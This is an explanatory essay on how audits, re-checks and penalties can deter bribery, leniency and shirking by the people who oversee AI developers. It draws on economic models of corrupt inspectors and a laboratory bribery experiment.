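# Deterring misconduct by those who oversee AI developers: audits and penalties for auditors, reviewers and regulators

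## Who oversees AI developers, and what counts as misconduct by an overseer?

AI oversight means checking whether the companies that build advanced AI systems follow the law and keep their own public promises. Government agencies do some of this work. Auditing firms, nonprofit research groups that test models for dangerous abilities, and reviewers employed by the companies themselves do much of the rest. Few people outside the industry paid these private overseers much attention until September 2026, when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading developers, pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. California's governor signed two laws on AI auditors the same month, as Jefferson Public Radio reported in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

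An overseer of AI developers might accept a favour from the company it examines, go easy on a client it hopes to keep, or sign a report on tests that nobody ran. A government worried about this can inspect the developers itself and punish those that break the rules, or it can check the overseers' reports and punish overseers for false ones. Most of the evidence on which approach deters more misconduct comes from fields much older than AI, such as pollution control and company accounting.

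### The three-party chain

The usual model of this problem comes from an economics paper, *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985), and has a principal at the top, a supervisor in the middle and an agent at the bottom. The principal wants something done but cannot watch the work. The agent does the work, and the supervisor's job is to observe the agent and report to the principal. One of Tirole's examples is a manager, a foreman and a worker. Another is voters, their government and a regulated firm.

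In AI, the principal is the public, or a legislature acting for it, which wants developers to build and release their systems safely. The agent is the developer, and the supervisor is whoever examines the developer and reports on it. From here on, "overseer" means the supervisor, whether an auditor, evaluator, reviewer, inspector or regulator, and "the overseen" means the developer.

The public needs the overseer because the overseer knows more than the public does, but that advantage also allows the overseer to collude with the developer. Tirole pointed out that a supervisor with a better view and more expertise can cover for the agent it supervises, for instance by overrating the agent's work. Hidden transfers between the two can sustain this collusion, and Tirole expected most of them to be non-monetary.

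In Tirole's model, the principal pays the supervisor, and the agent must hide anything it gives the supervisor. In AI oversight, the developer often chooses the overseer openly, may pay its fees, and decides whether it gets access to the next model. A favour that Tirole's agent would have had to hide can therefore look like an ordinary contract renewal.

A chain of oversight can also have more than three parties. A legislature may create a regulator, which licenses an auditor to examine a developer. The auditor then oversees the developer and is itself overseen by the regulator.

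### The kinds of overseer

In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) sort AI auditors by how independent they are of the developer: its own staff, outsiders it selects or pays, and independent outsiders. Actual overseers fall into these groups, though not always neatly.

The closest overseers are internal reviewers, the safety staff or internal audit teams who examine a system before and after release. They usually see the most, but they answer to executives who want the product released. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most advanced developers, describes pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early. It argues that internal audit alone is not independent enough to give outsiders credible assurance.

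Developers also hire auditors under commercial contracts, typically to check the company against a written standard. This practice is most established in information security, where some leading developers already buy SOC 2 audits, a common type of audit that examines how a company protects data.

The work of outside evaluators is less standardised. They test models for dangerous capabilities or review a developer's own account of the risks. The best known are small nonprofits and specialist firms: METR, Apollo Research (which concentrates on deceptive behaviour by AI systems) and SecureBio (biological risks). In October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access like an employee's and was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR,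 Transluce and Goodfire (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). The newsletter writer Mowshowitz liked the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fell short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

The line between a hired auditor and an outside evaluator is blurry because philanthropy and payments from developers together fund most evaluation groups, according to Brundage and colleagues. They estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating the safety of the most advanced systems, and in a pool that small, people move between organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), a hostile account of the field, traces staff and funding ties between evaluators, AI companies and a few charities. Such ties are not misconduct, but they will create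 temptations to commit it.

Some auditors get their role from statute. One of the new California laws sets standards for "independent verification organizations", private bodies that the state may designate to assess AI systems. The European Union gives a similar role to notified bodies, which member states authorise to assess whether certain products, including some high-risk AI systems, comply with the law.

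Government testing institutes are public bodies that have technical staff but usually no power to punish. Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff, £66 million in yearly funding and access to leading models before their release. It recruited several of its leaders from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it too is not fully separate from the industry. According to the trade association techUK (2024), the institute is not a regulator, and developers still decide whether to release their systems.

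A regulator, by contrast, can compel and punish developers. Public prosecutors have some of the same power, and California has used it to sue OpenAI over its handling of this year's incidents.

Other industries divide this work in very different ways. Stein and colleagues split an audit into three steps (designing it, collecting evidence and judging the evidence) and compared nine high-risk fields in the United States. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in every step. For the security of radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and a public body judges only the auditors. Public involvement tends to be greater where the potential harm is severe, the risks are uncertain, the information is sensitive and checking a firm's claims is expensive. Stein and colleagues recommend direct public involvement in the most critical AI tests for the same reasons, though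 their comparison did not measure which arrangement works best.

### Five ways an overseer can fail

Several works distinguish between kinds of auditing failure. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, has separate entries for conflicts of interest, auditors who lack the capacity a job demands, and auditor failure. A study of deterrence needs finer distinctions, because a penalty that stops one kind of failure may have no effect on another.

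Collusion is an agreement in which the party being overseen rewards the overseer for a false report. Suppose a developer's executive tells the lead evaluator that a well-paid job is waiting if a finding about cyberattacks disappears from the report, and the evaluator removes it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor found from an earlier bargain in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking. An evaluator paid not to look would have no damning test result to hide, so a search of the files for a suppressed finding would turn up nothing.

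Leniency for repeat business requires no agreement with the developer. The overseer writes a favorable report to keep a paying client or, in AI, its access to future models. For example (again invented), an evaluator might move an alarming result from the summary to an appendix a month before its contract comes up for renewal. The pressure is documented. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they "have to be careful" because they want developers to let them back in. Her account is second-hand and does not identify any report that changed. Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators, describe the same implicit pressure to soften conclusions.

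The obvious remedy is to ban payment that depends on an evaluation's result, as more than 100 signatories request in the open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (AI Evaluator Forum, 2026). This would prohibit the crudest collusion, but evaluators on a flat fee could still worry that an unfavorable report will lose them the next contract. The signatories therefore also want funding that continues even after such a report.

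In practice the two failures overlap. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a fictional evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from the company he is evaluating. He also fears that a harsh report would end his invitations, and he writes a favourable one. Nobody states a bargain, so an investigator would struggle to tell which failure occurred.

Shirking means reporting without having done the checking. Suppose an evaluator agrees to three weeks of adversarial testing, but runs a standard set of questions in two days, copies the rest from the developer's own documents, and calls the result an independent assessment. The offence is the false description. Brundage and colleagues propose a basic level of audit in which the auditor takes many of the company's statements largely at face value. That is acceptable as long as the auditor discloses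 it in the report.

Leaking or misusing confidential access mostly harms the developer, while the other failures harm the public. OpenAI's assessors may see source code, training data and unreleased models. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, so an evaluator who traded on what he saw there, or passed it to a rival, could make a large profit (this example is also hypothetical). People disagree about where legitimate disclosure ends. CNBC (2026), in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, reported that OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, and OpenAI disputes their account. Although the case involves a developer's staff rather than an overseer, an overly broad penalty for leaks could easily keep evaluators from hearing, or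 publishing, what the public needs to know.

An honest error is not misconduct. For example, an evaluator might spend a week trying to make a model write working attack code, fail, and say so. Months later, another team might succeed by prompting the same model differently. The evaluator's report would have been wrong, but the evaluator would have neither lied nor skipped the work.

Errors of this sort are likely to be common. Krywko (2026), in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, notes that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, raises doubts about the state of the science as well as about independence. Brundage and colleagues warn of testing windows that sometimes shrink to days and of companies that quietly substitute a weaker version of a model when their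 servers are overloaded.

Punishing honest errors makes little sense as deterrence, because nobody chooses to make them. Penalties might make evaluators somewhat more careful, but they might also lead good evaluators to hedge every sentence or turn the work down. Carelessness falls between honest error and deliberate misconduct, and a fair rule must judge it against what a competent evaluator would have done with the same time and access.

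Honest error and misconduct by an overseer look the same to the public, which sees a reassuring report and, later, a dangerous model. The direction of the mistakes is weak evidence here, though it is useful in many fields, where honest mistakes should go in both directions and bought or lenient ones favour the client. As Brundage and colleagues point out, the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower limit on what the system can do, so even a scrupulous evaluator will tend to err on the reassuring side. Telling error from misconduct therefore takes evidence about the work itself: the logs, the hours spent, the earlier drafts, and the results when someone competent repeats the test.

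### Two levers, and what makes them deter

A direct audit is a check on an overseen party that leads to a penalty for that party. For example, a regulator carries out a direct audit when it inspects a developer, finds a missing safeguard and fines the company. The British institute's tests are not direct audits because they do not lead to penalties.

A re-check is a second, independent review of something an overseer has already reported on, meant to catch false reports. For AI, it might mean asking another team to repeat an evaluation on the same version of the model. Any penalty from a re-check falls on the overseer.

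Deterrence means that people refrain from misconduct because of the consequences they expect. It depends mainly on detection probability, which is the chance that someone finds the violation or false report, and severity, which is how much the wrongdoer then loses. An overseer's potential loss, called its stake, can be a fine, a licence, a wage or future clients. Detection probability multiplied by severity gives the expected penalty, which has to exceed the gain from cheating.

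Suppose a lenient report wins an evaluator a repeat contract worth $400,000, which is within the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate a basic audit could cost. Suppose also that re-checkers examine one report in ten and always recognise a false one, and that being caught costs the evaluator $1 million. The expected penalty is then $100,000, so leniency pays. Re-checking half of all reports would raise the expected penalty to $500,000, and leniency would stop paying. Raising the loss to $5 million while still re-checking one report in ten would have the same effect in theory, but a small nonprofit may not have $5 million to lose.

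A re-check must also be able to detect false reports. If the second team recognises only half of those it examines, the probability of detection halves. Its ability to recognise them depends on access to the underlying information. In November 2026 METR published a review of how fast Anthropic's AI development was speeding up. An Anthropic co-founder conceded that the company had "redacted a lot", and defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping others go faster (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). Whatever the merits of that defence, the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check.

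### Two outcomes that can move apart

Auditing or penalizing overseers might change how they behave, how developers behave, or both. Improving one group's behavior does not guarantee an improvement in the other's.

An evaluator might become honest without changing the outcome, because the developer could release the model despite a bad report or hire a different evaluator. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that AI audits could repeat the history of bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could effectively shop for the rating they wanted. Punishing one rating agency does little if sellers can switch to a more lenient one. Developers who fear a regulator's own inspections might also improve their safeguards while their auditors stay as lax as before.

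The distinction also affects how to read the data. Suppose re-checks make every evaluator honest while developers change nothing. Reported violations would rise, and someone who judged developers by those reports would conclude that safety had got worse, when only the reporting had improved. To find out whether developers changed, a researcher needs a measure of their conduct that does not depend on the overseers being studied.

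## Why would punishing an overseer change what the overseen do?

Penalizing inspectors who take bribes can deter firms from breaking the rules, because it makes bribes more expensive. An inspector with more to lose will charge more for a false report, and at some price the violation is no longer worth committing.

### Giving enforcers something to lose

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, asked how a government can keep its police and inspectors honest when it catches only some of those who take bribes. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they would lose income if dismissed. Jing and Riyanto (2022), in *Certainty and Severity of Punishment in Crime and Corruption Deterrence*, quote the rule that the extra pay should rise with the size of the bribes on offer and fall as detection becomes more likely.

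Olken (2017), in *Corruption Lecture*, a set of teaching notes from MIT, derives the amount. An enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v in another job. Someone offers him a bribe b. If he refuses, he keeps w. If he accepts, his employer catches him with probability p and he ends up with v; otherwise he has both w and b. The two choices are worth the same to him when

w − v = b(1 − p)/p.

The extra pay needed to deter an enforcer from taking a bribe of 20 is 40 if the chance of detection is one in three, and 180 if it is one in ten. Becker and Stigler counted all of an enforcer's future salary and his pension among what he would lose if caught, so an employer can spread the extra pay over a career. They concluded that even a low chance of detection could be enough to eliminate corruption.

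The scheme is expensive because every enforcer gets the premium, including those nobody would try to bribe. Becker and Stigler suggested recovering the money by charging each new enforcer an entry fee equal to the premium, so that over his career he would earn only the market wage. In theory the government could also save on detection by charging a very large fee and checking almost nobody. The practical objection, given in Olken's notes, is that a government holding large entry fees has a motive to fire people without cause.

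### What the violator ends up paying

Becker and Stigler's rule takes the bribe as given. To find out what happens to violations, one has to work out how large the bribe will be. Ortner and Chassang (2017), in *Making Corruption Harder*, built a model that does this, and a simplified version needs only four quantities:

- G is what a firm gains from a violation.
- k is what the firm loses if the overseer honestly reports the violation.
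- S is the overseer's stake, which it loses if a re-check finds its report to be false.
- p is the probability that a re-check finds a false report.

Suppose the firm has committed the violation and the overseer has seen it. An honest report costs the overseer nothing, but a false one carries an expected loss of pS, where p is the probability of losing S. The overseer will therefore accept any bribe above pS, and the firm will pay it if it is less than k, the amount an honest report would cost the firm. The violation thus costs the firm the smaller of pS and k, so violations stop only if both are at least as large as G, the firm's gain from the violation.

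Let G be 20, k be 40 and S be 60. The honest-report penalty of 40 is comfortably above the gain. The cheapest bribe is 60p, which reaches 20 when p is 1/3, so the government has to be able to catch one false report in three. (Becker and Stigler's premium of 40 fits with this stake of 60. In Olken's version an enforcer who gets caught also loses the bribe of 20, whereas here the overseer keeps it.)

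So far, the re-check has led to a penalty only for the overseer. Ortner and Chassang assume this because in their model the bribed overseer destroys the evidence a prosecutor would need against the firm. But evidence often survives. A second team that repeats a safety test and gets an alarming result learns something about both the system and the first team. If the firm then also pays k, a violator who bribes the overseer expects to lose pS through the bribe and pk through the re-check. The condition becomes p(k + S) ≥ G, with k still at least G.

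| Who loses when a re-check finds a false report | What a bribing violator expects to pay | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| The firm only | pk | 1/2 |
| The overseer only | pS | 1/3 |
| Both | p(k + S) | 1/5 |

In the first case, the overseer has nothing to lose, so it will lie for a very small payment. The re-check then works like a direct audit of the firm, with a one-in-two chance of catching it. The other two cases need fewer re-checks because they add a second penalty or substitute a larger one. In this calculation, fining the overseer deters no better than fining the firm the same amount.

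Under free bargaining, it matters little which of the two pays. If the government cut the firm's penalty from 40 to 20 and raised the overseer's from 60 to 80, the overseer would charge a larger bribe, and the firm would be no better off. The required p would still be 1/5. But if the firm's penalty fell to 10 and the overseer's rose to 90, the firm would no longer need a bribe, even though the total would still be 100. It could violate the rule, let the overseer report it honestly, pay 10 and keep the other 10 of its gain.

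Penalties for overseers don't change what the overseen do if honest reports have no consequences. If k is below G, no value of S or p can make up for it. For an AI developer, the loss k could be a fine, a delayed release or a lost customer.

In the model, an honest public inspectorate that audited half of all firms directly would deter these violations without any other overseers. A system of overseers with both penalties needs one check of every firm plus re-checks of a fifth of them, or 1.2 checks per firm against 0.5. Overseers therefore save work only if each of their checks takes less work than one by the government, or if somebody wants those checks for another reason. They may still save public money, since the firms often pay for the first check.

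Preventing violations is also easier than preventing cover-ups. At p = 1/3, with only the overseer punished, a firm gains nothing by planning a violation. But a firm that breaks the rule by accident will pay a bribe of 20 to avoid a penalty of 40. To stop that bribe too, pS would have to reach k, which requires a detection probability of 2/3. This matters in any field where dangerous failures are often accidents.

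### Fines and bounties

If re-checks punish only the overseer, raising the fine for the violation itself (k) from 40 to 80 leaves the bribe at 20. This deters nobody new and gives a violator more reason to pay the bribe. Garoupa and Jellal make a similar argument with a richer model in *Information Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*. A higher sanction for the original offence makes collusion more likely, so the government has to spend more on detecting corruption, and the best sanction may be lower than the maximum available.

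Rewarding overseers for reporting violations could also deter bribery. *The Private Enforcement of Law* (Landes and Posner, 1974) examines a second proposal by Becker and Stigler, in which private enforcers catch violators and keep the fines. If the fine were 40, an overseer who could collect it by reporting honestly would not accept less than 40 for a false report, so the firm would save nothing by bribing. Landes and Posner observe that such a bribe is itself much like private enforcement, since the offender still pays whoever found the offence.

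They object that the proposal produces too much enforcement. A government sets a fine above the harm done so that it needs to catch only some offenders. But a high fine gives an enforcer who keeps it a reason to spend more on catching them.

Bounties also tempt overseers to accuse the innocent, because re-checks miss some false accusations, just as they miss some false clearances. With p at 1/3 and S at 60, the expected penalty for a false accusation is 20. An overseer that could keep a bonus of more than 20 for every violation it reported would therefore do best to report one every time.

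### Where the assumptions give way

The most serious problem is that the overseer can't lose more than it has, and Ortner and Chassang assume it can lose only its wage. If S is 12 instead of 60, even certain detection raises the bribe to only 12, and a violation worth 20 is still profitable. Punishing the firm as well makes deterrence possible again, at a detection probability of about 0.38. Under free bargaining, it matters little which side is penalized, as long as both can pay. When the overseer is small and the firm is rich, most of the penalty has to fall on the firm.

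The model also assumes that the overseer sees every violation. If it sees only half, the firm pays the bribe only half the time, so the bribe has to reach 40 to cancel a gain of 20. That takes a p of 2/3 instead of 1/3. The penalty of 40 that the firm faces when the overseer reports honestly is also just enough. If the overseer missed slightly more than half of violations, no amount of re-checking would stop the violations with these penalties.

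A risk-neutral overseer treats a one-in-three chance of losing 60 the same as a certain loss of 20. Most people would want more than 20 to take that gamble, so the model probably understates the bribe a typical overseer would demand. A cautious overseer would also fear a large, rare penalty more than a small, frequent one with the same average, while an overseer who likes risk would fear the small, frequent one more.

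The model sets the bribe at the least the overseer would accept, which is the best case for the violator. An overseer who could hold out for more would deter violations better, because a larger bribe leaves the firm with less of the gain. Such an overseer might demand up to 40, the cost to the firm of an honest report. If the two sides split the difference, the bribe would be 20 even with no re-checks, and the firm would gain nothing from the violation.

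But this holds only if the two sides bargain after the violation. If they agree in advance, the overseer can't demand more than the violation is worth to the firm, because the firm can decide not to commit it. The violation goes ahead whenever G exceeds the overseer's risk, pS, and the two sides share the difference. Ortner and Chassang think bargaining in advance is more plausible where the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, as AI developers and their evaluators often do.

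Repeat dealings also lower the bribe. If a favourable report earns the overseer a renewed contract worth 15, and the firm would have to hire someone anyway, the firm needs to add only pS − 15 in cash. Making a violation worth 20 unprofitable then requires pS to reach 35, which raises the necessary detection probability from 1/3 to 7/12. If pS is below 15, the overseer writes the false report without a bribe.

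Some firms threaten overseers instead of bribing them. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2016), Chassang and Padró i Miquel study a firm that can retaliate against an overseer who reports it. If the government acts on every report and only on reports, the firm can infer from any intervention that the overseer reported it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel propose making the government's response less revealing, for instance by sometimes intervening when nobody has reported anything.

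Finally, the claim that it matters little which side is penalized assumes that neither side will report the other. A lighter penalty for one side might encourage it to report. Pramanik (2022), in *A study on bribery networks with a focus on harassment bribery*, describes later work by Basu, Basu and Cordella (2016) in which punishing the two sides unequally ends bribery only if reporting it is easy. When penalties affect reporting, they also affect the probability of detection, and Spengler (2012), in *Endogenous Detection of Collaborative Crime*, includes this effect in a bribery game.

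### Keeping the overseer's stake secret

In the simple model, the firm knows exactly how much the overseer has to lose and can offer a bribe that just covers it. Ortner and Chassang's main idea is to keep the firm from knowing this amount. The government announces which wages it pays overseers and how common each one is, but only the overseer knows its own wage. The firm therefore has to guess how much to offer, and if it offers too little, the overseer reports honestly and the firm faces a penalty of 40.

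Jing and Riyanto tested a version of the model with four wages in a laboratory. Half of the overseers earn 0, and the rest are equally likely to earn 30, 48 or 60. An overseer caught lying loses its wage. When p is 1/3, the bribes these overseers require are slightly more than 0, 10, 16 and 20. The firm therefore has four offers worth considering, since any amount in between costs more without persuading more overseers.

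| Bribe offered (just above) | Chance that the overseer accepts | Average bribe paid | Average penalty from honest reports | Left from a gain of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| 10 | 2/3 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 0 |
| 16 | 5/6 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 0 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

Each time the firm raises its offer, it pays more to the overseers who would have accepted less, and this extra expense equals what it saves in penalties, so it gains nothing from any offer. The average wage is 23, whereas a government that paid all its overseers equally would have to pay each of them 60.

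If the firm offers a bribe b and the overseer accepts with probability A, the firm's expected net gain is G − k + (k − b)A. The government sets wages so that this is never above zero, which requires A to be at most (k − G)/(k − b) for every bribe. With the numbers above, that limit is 1/2 for a bribe near 0 and 2/3 for a bribe of 10, as in the table. The more finely the government varies the wage, the less it has to pay. A split between 0 and 60 costs 30 on average, and the cheapest continuous range costs about 18.4.

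A wage of zero is artificial, because real people would not take the job, but it is the stake that matters. Ortner and Chassang note that the government could instead pay everyone the same and secretly vary how closely it watches them. In the example, it could give every overseer a stake of 60 and set their chances of detection at 0, 1/6, 4/15 and 1/3, in the same proportions as before. The average chance of detection would be about 13%, but the scheme would deter as much as a uniform 33% chance. For this to work, each overseer would have to know how closely it was being watched, and the firm would have to have no way of finding out.

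Their real-life example is Operation Ampscam in New York City. Police officers posed as electrical inspectors and arrested contractors who offered them money to approve poor work. Contractors couldn't tell whether an inspector was an ordinary one or a police officer, who would be much harder to bribe.

An overseer could tell the firm its wage, but the firm has reason to doubt the claim, since an overseer with a low wage could ask for a larger bribe by pretending to have a high one. Ortner and Chassang find that keeping wages secret retains some value even when the two sides can bargain in sophisticated ways. They assume that overseers can't prove what they earn, though a written contract might let them do so. An overseer would find it harder to prove how closely it is scrutinized, which is one reason Ortner and Chassang suggest varying scrutiny instead of pay.

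Firms may already be unsure how much an overseer would demand to lie, because some people are more scrupulous than others. Adding uncertainty through random wages doesn't always help. They reduce violations for a given budget if most overseers have few scruples, but can backfire if most would demand a great deal to lie, because the firm might then meet an overseer whose low pay makes them cheap to bribe. A government is unlikely to know which case applies, because that depends on how scrupulous overseers are.

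Ortner and Chassang propose a way to use overseers' own reports to tell whether changing the mix of overseers' stakes would reduce violations. Counting reports isn't enough, because they prove that a policy change can raise or lower the number of reported violations whether actual violations rise or fall. Their method compares reports from overseers with different stakes who face the same firms at the same time. If a small shift in the mix of stakes would produce more reports while firms' behavior stayed the same, the shift will reduce violations once firms adjust. More reports mean that more bribes are failing, and firms will eventually notice.

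### Reports without work

An overseer needs no bribe to skip the checks and write a clean report, which might save it 5. If a re-check would expose this with probability p, and the overseer would then lose a stake S, it can expect to lose more than it saves whenever pS is greater than 5. With a stake of 60, a one-in-ten chance of exposure would be enough, so shirking looks much easier to deter than collusion.

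But a lazy report is often correct. If only one firm in ten breaks the rules, an overseer who clears every firm without looking is right nine times out of ten. A re-check that only repeats the test will find nothing wrong with those nine reports. In the example, even with a detection probability of 1/3, the shirker's expected penalty would then be only 2, less than the effort it saves. The better deterrence works, the rarer violations become and the safer it is for an overseer to stop looking. A re-check meant to catch shirking therefore has to cover the overseer's logs as well as its answer.

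Paying overseers for each violation they find doesn't solve this either. Buechel and Muehlheusser (2014), in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, consider an authority that sees only how many offenders its inspector catches. Suppose 100 firms' gains from breaking a rule are spread evenly between zero and the size of the fine. If the inspector catches 20% of violators, 80 firms will break the rule and he'll catch 16. If he catches 80%, only 20 firms will break it and he'll also catch 16. The authority can't tell which rate he chose and would pay him the same for either, so he'll choose the lower one, which takes less effort.

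No scheme based on the number of violators caught can get the inspector to work harder than the lowest effort that produces that number. In this example the number peaks at 25, when he catches half of all violators. No amount of pay will therefore get him to catch more than half, and at least 50 firms will keep breaking the rule. Buechel and Muehlheusser find that inspectors who care strongly about preventing violations may keep a close watch without being paid for it. Raising the bounty can make these inspectors less vigilant, because more violations must occur for them to catch more.

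### Who punishes the punishers?

The calculations so far all assume that whoever runs the re-checks is honest. But an official who catches an inspector taking bribes could take one too. Basu, Bhattacharya and Mishra analysed this recursive problem in 1992, using a model in which the parties bargain over the bribe. Pramanik, who describes their work, gives the example of a police officer who asked him for a bribe while handling his passport application in India in 2007. When Pramanik refused, the officer lowered the amount but said he couldn't waive it, because he had to share the money with others.

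In the four-quantity model, an overseer caught in a false report loses 60, but it can try to bribe the re-checker. If the re-checker also has a stake of 60 and a one-in-three chance of detection, it will bury the finding for a third of that stake, or 20. The overseer then loses only 20 if caught, so it will lie for a third of 20, or about 7, and a violation worth 20 is profitable again. Restoring deterrence at this detection probability would require a stake of 180 for the re-checker, 540 for the official above it, and so on up the chain.

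That is pessimistic because it assumes everyone settles for the minimum they would accept. If each official instead splits the gain evenly with the person he catches, the chain weakens deterrence but doesn't eliminate it. Even with an endless series of corrupt officials, each facing a penalty of 60, an overseer who was caught would still have to pay 36 to be let off. Stopping the original violation would require a detection probability of 1/2 at every level instead of 1/3.

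The chance of getting caught also depends on how many officials are corrupt. In a model in Olken's notes, this chance equals the share of officials who are honest. If the extra pay from staying in the job equals the size of the bribe, officials do better by being honest when fewer than half of them are corrupt, and by being corrupt when more than half are. The same institution, paying the same wages, can therefore end up with all its officials honest or all of them corrupt. A temporary crackdown that pushes the corrupt share below half could have a permanent effect.

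Another reply is that some evidence of a false report doesn't pass through an official. Ortner and Chassang mention accidents, visible pollution and tips from people with a grievance against the firm. An overseer would have to bribe many people to suppress evidence of an explosion. But such evidence tends to arrive late, which matters most when the first visible sign is the disaster that the oversight was meant to prevent.

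Rahman (2012), in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?*, proposes testing the monitor with cases whose answers the principal already knows. In his model, the principal occasionally tells a worker, in secret, to shirk, and rewards the monitor for catching it. The monitor doesn't know when this will happen, so it has a reason to watch all the time. Airports similarly send dummy weapons through baggage scanners to see whether the screeners notice.

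Planted cases address the problem that lazy reports are often correct. An overseer that clears everyone without looking will miss every planted violation, even if real ones have almost disappeared. With a stake of 60 and an effort cost of 5, planting a violation in one case out of twelve is enough to make shirking unprofitable. The principal also doesn't need a second expert to decide whether the report was false, so there is one fewer person to bribe.

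Planted cases are less reliable against collusion. A firm that wants to buy a false report can approach the overseer privately and explain that its violation is real. The overseer can't be sure that the offer isn't part of the test, and that doubt may deter it, as it was supposed to deter contractors in New York. But a firm that has dealt with the same overseer for years may be able to convince it that the offer is genuine. Rahman's scheme removes a layer of inspectors, but it still depends on an honest principal to plant the cases, keep them secret and impose the penalty when the overseer misses one.

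## What happens in the laboratory when monitors and officials face checks and penalties?

Outsiders seldom see bribes being paid, and few inspectors know their true chance of getting caught. Laboratory experiments avoid both problems because the researcher records every offer and sets the probability of detection. Jing and Riyanto used an experiment to test Ortner and Chassang's model, in which a firm that breaks a rule can bribe its overseer to file a false report.

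### When only the monitor can lose

The 198 participants, all undergraduates in Singapore, played in pairs as an employee and a monitor. The instructions never mentioned crime or bribery. The employee chose between production method A, worth 10 units of experimental money, and method B, worth 30. Method B was the violation, and the employee paid a fine of 40 if the monitor reported it. The employee could offer the monitor money to report method A instead, and a monitor who accepted had to make the false report. The computer caught false reports with a probability that both players knew, and a monitor who got caught lost that round's wage.

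The employee lost nothing when this happened. Under the instructions, the fine would not apply even if the authority later found out the truth. Jing and Riyanto varied only the detection probability and the wage, so they changed only the monitor's incentives. No group included direct audits of the employee, so the experiment can't show whether checking overseers deters more than checking the people they oversee.

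Each student played 24 rounds in one role and then 24 in the other. Every round, the computer drew a new wage that only the monitor saw, and half of the draws were zero. The paper describes the pairs as fixed, but the sample instructions in its appendix told students that the pairs would change every round. The discrepancy could matter because people who keep meeting the same partner can learn whether to trust that partner with a bribe.

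The experiment had six groups. In one half of the experiment, the probability of detection started at 1/2 and wages were low. In the other half, it started at 1/4 and wages were twice as high, so a monitor who lied could expect to lose the same amount in both halves. From each starting point, Jing and Riyanto raised either the detection probability or the wages by half.

| Detection probability | Possible wages | Rounds with a violation | Rounds with an accepted bribe |
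|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (starting point) | 0, 15, 24, 30 | 60.0% | 38.2% |
| 3/4 | 0, 15, 24, 30 | 48.2% | 23.1% |
| 1/2 | 0, 22.5, 36, 45 | 54.5% | 28.3% |
| 1/4 (starting point) | 0, 30, 48, 60 | 53.4% | 31.6% |
| 3/8 | 0, 30, 48, 60 | 56.9% | 31.6% |
| 1/4 | 0, 45, 72, 90 | 58.5% | 36.5% |

When the probability of detection started at 1/2, raising it to 3/4 cut the share of rounds in which monitors accepted bribes from 38.2% to 23.1%, and raising their wages cut it to 28.3%. Neither drop is likely to be due to chance.

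Employees responded less. Their violations fell from 60.0% to 48.2% with more detection. If detection had no effect, a difference that large would still arise by chance about 7% of the time (a p-value of 0.072, when researchers usually want less than 0.05). With higher wages for monitors, violations fell only to 54.5%, a drop that could easily be due to chance. However, when Jing and Riyanto adjusted for students' age, attitude to risk and other characteristics, both changes significantly reduced the odds of a violation, by about 55% for detection and 49% for wages. The evidence that a monitor's wage affects the employee therefore depends on the statistical method.

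Monitors covered for employees in roughly 64% of violations when the probability of detection was 1/2 and 48% when it was 3/4. These figures divide accepted bribes by violations, and they are rough because employees sometimes offered money without having broken the rule. Employees who broke the rule were thus much more likely to pay the fine when detection was more likely, but they still broke it in almost half of all rounds.

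When the chance of detection started at 1/4, neither change helped. Accepted bribes stayed at 31.6% when the chance of detection rose to 3/8, and they rose to 36.5% when wages went up. Violations rose slightly in both cases. None of these increases is statistically significant, but higher wages should have reduced accepted bribes.

Larger bribes seem to explain it. The average offer, counting rounds without one as zero, rose from 4.65 to 5.63 when wages went up. Monitors with higher wages were less likely to accept an offer of a given size, but the larger offers more than made up for this. Jing and Riyanto call this a "cobra effect", after a story about a bounty on cobras in India that led people to breed them.

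In the theory, larger bribes make violations unprofitable. The Singapore employees did pay larger bribes, but generally much less than the 20 units that a violation was worth. Part of the extra penalty therefore became a transfer from employees to monitors. Jing and Riyanto note that Basu, Basu and Cordella had predicted such an adjustment.

Jing and Riyanto conclude that detection has to be fairly likely before more checks or higher stakes will work. They suggest that students didn't take a one-in-four chance of being caught seriously. That is plausible, but two starting points are too few to locate a threshold or be confident that one exists. The group that started at one in four had only 22 students, the fewest of any group. Jing and Riyanto also compared the groups in pairs and did not test whether the effect of a change differed between the two halves of the experiment.

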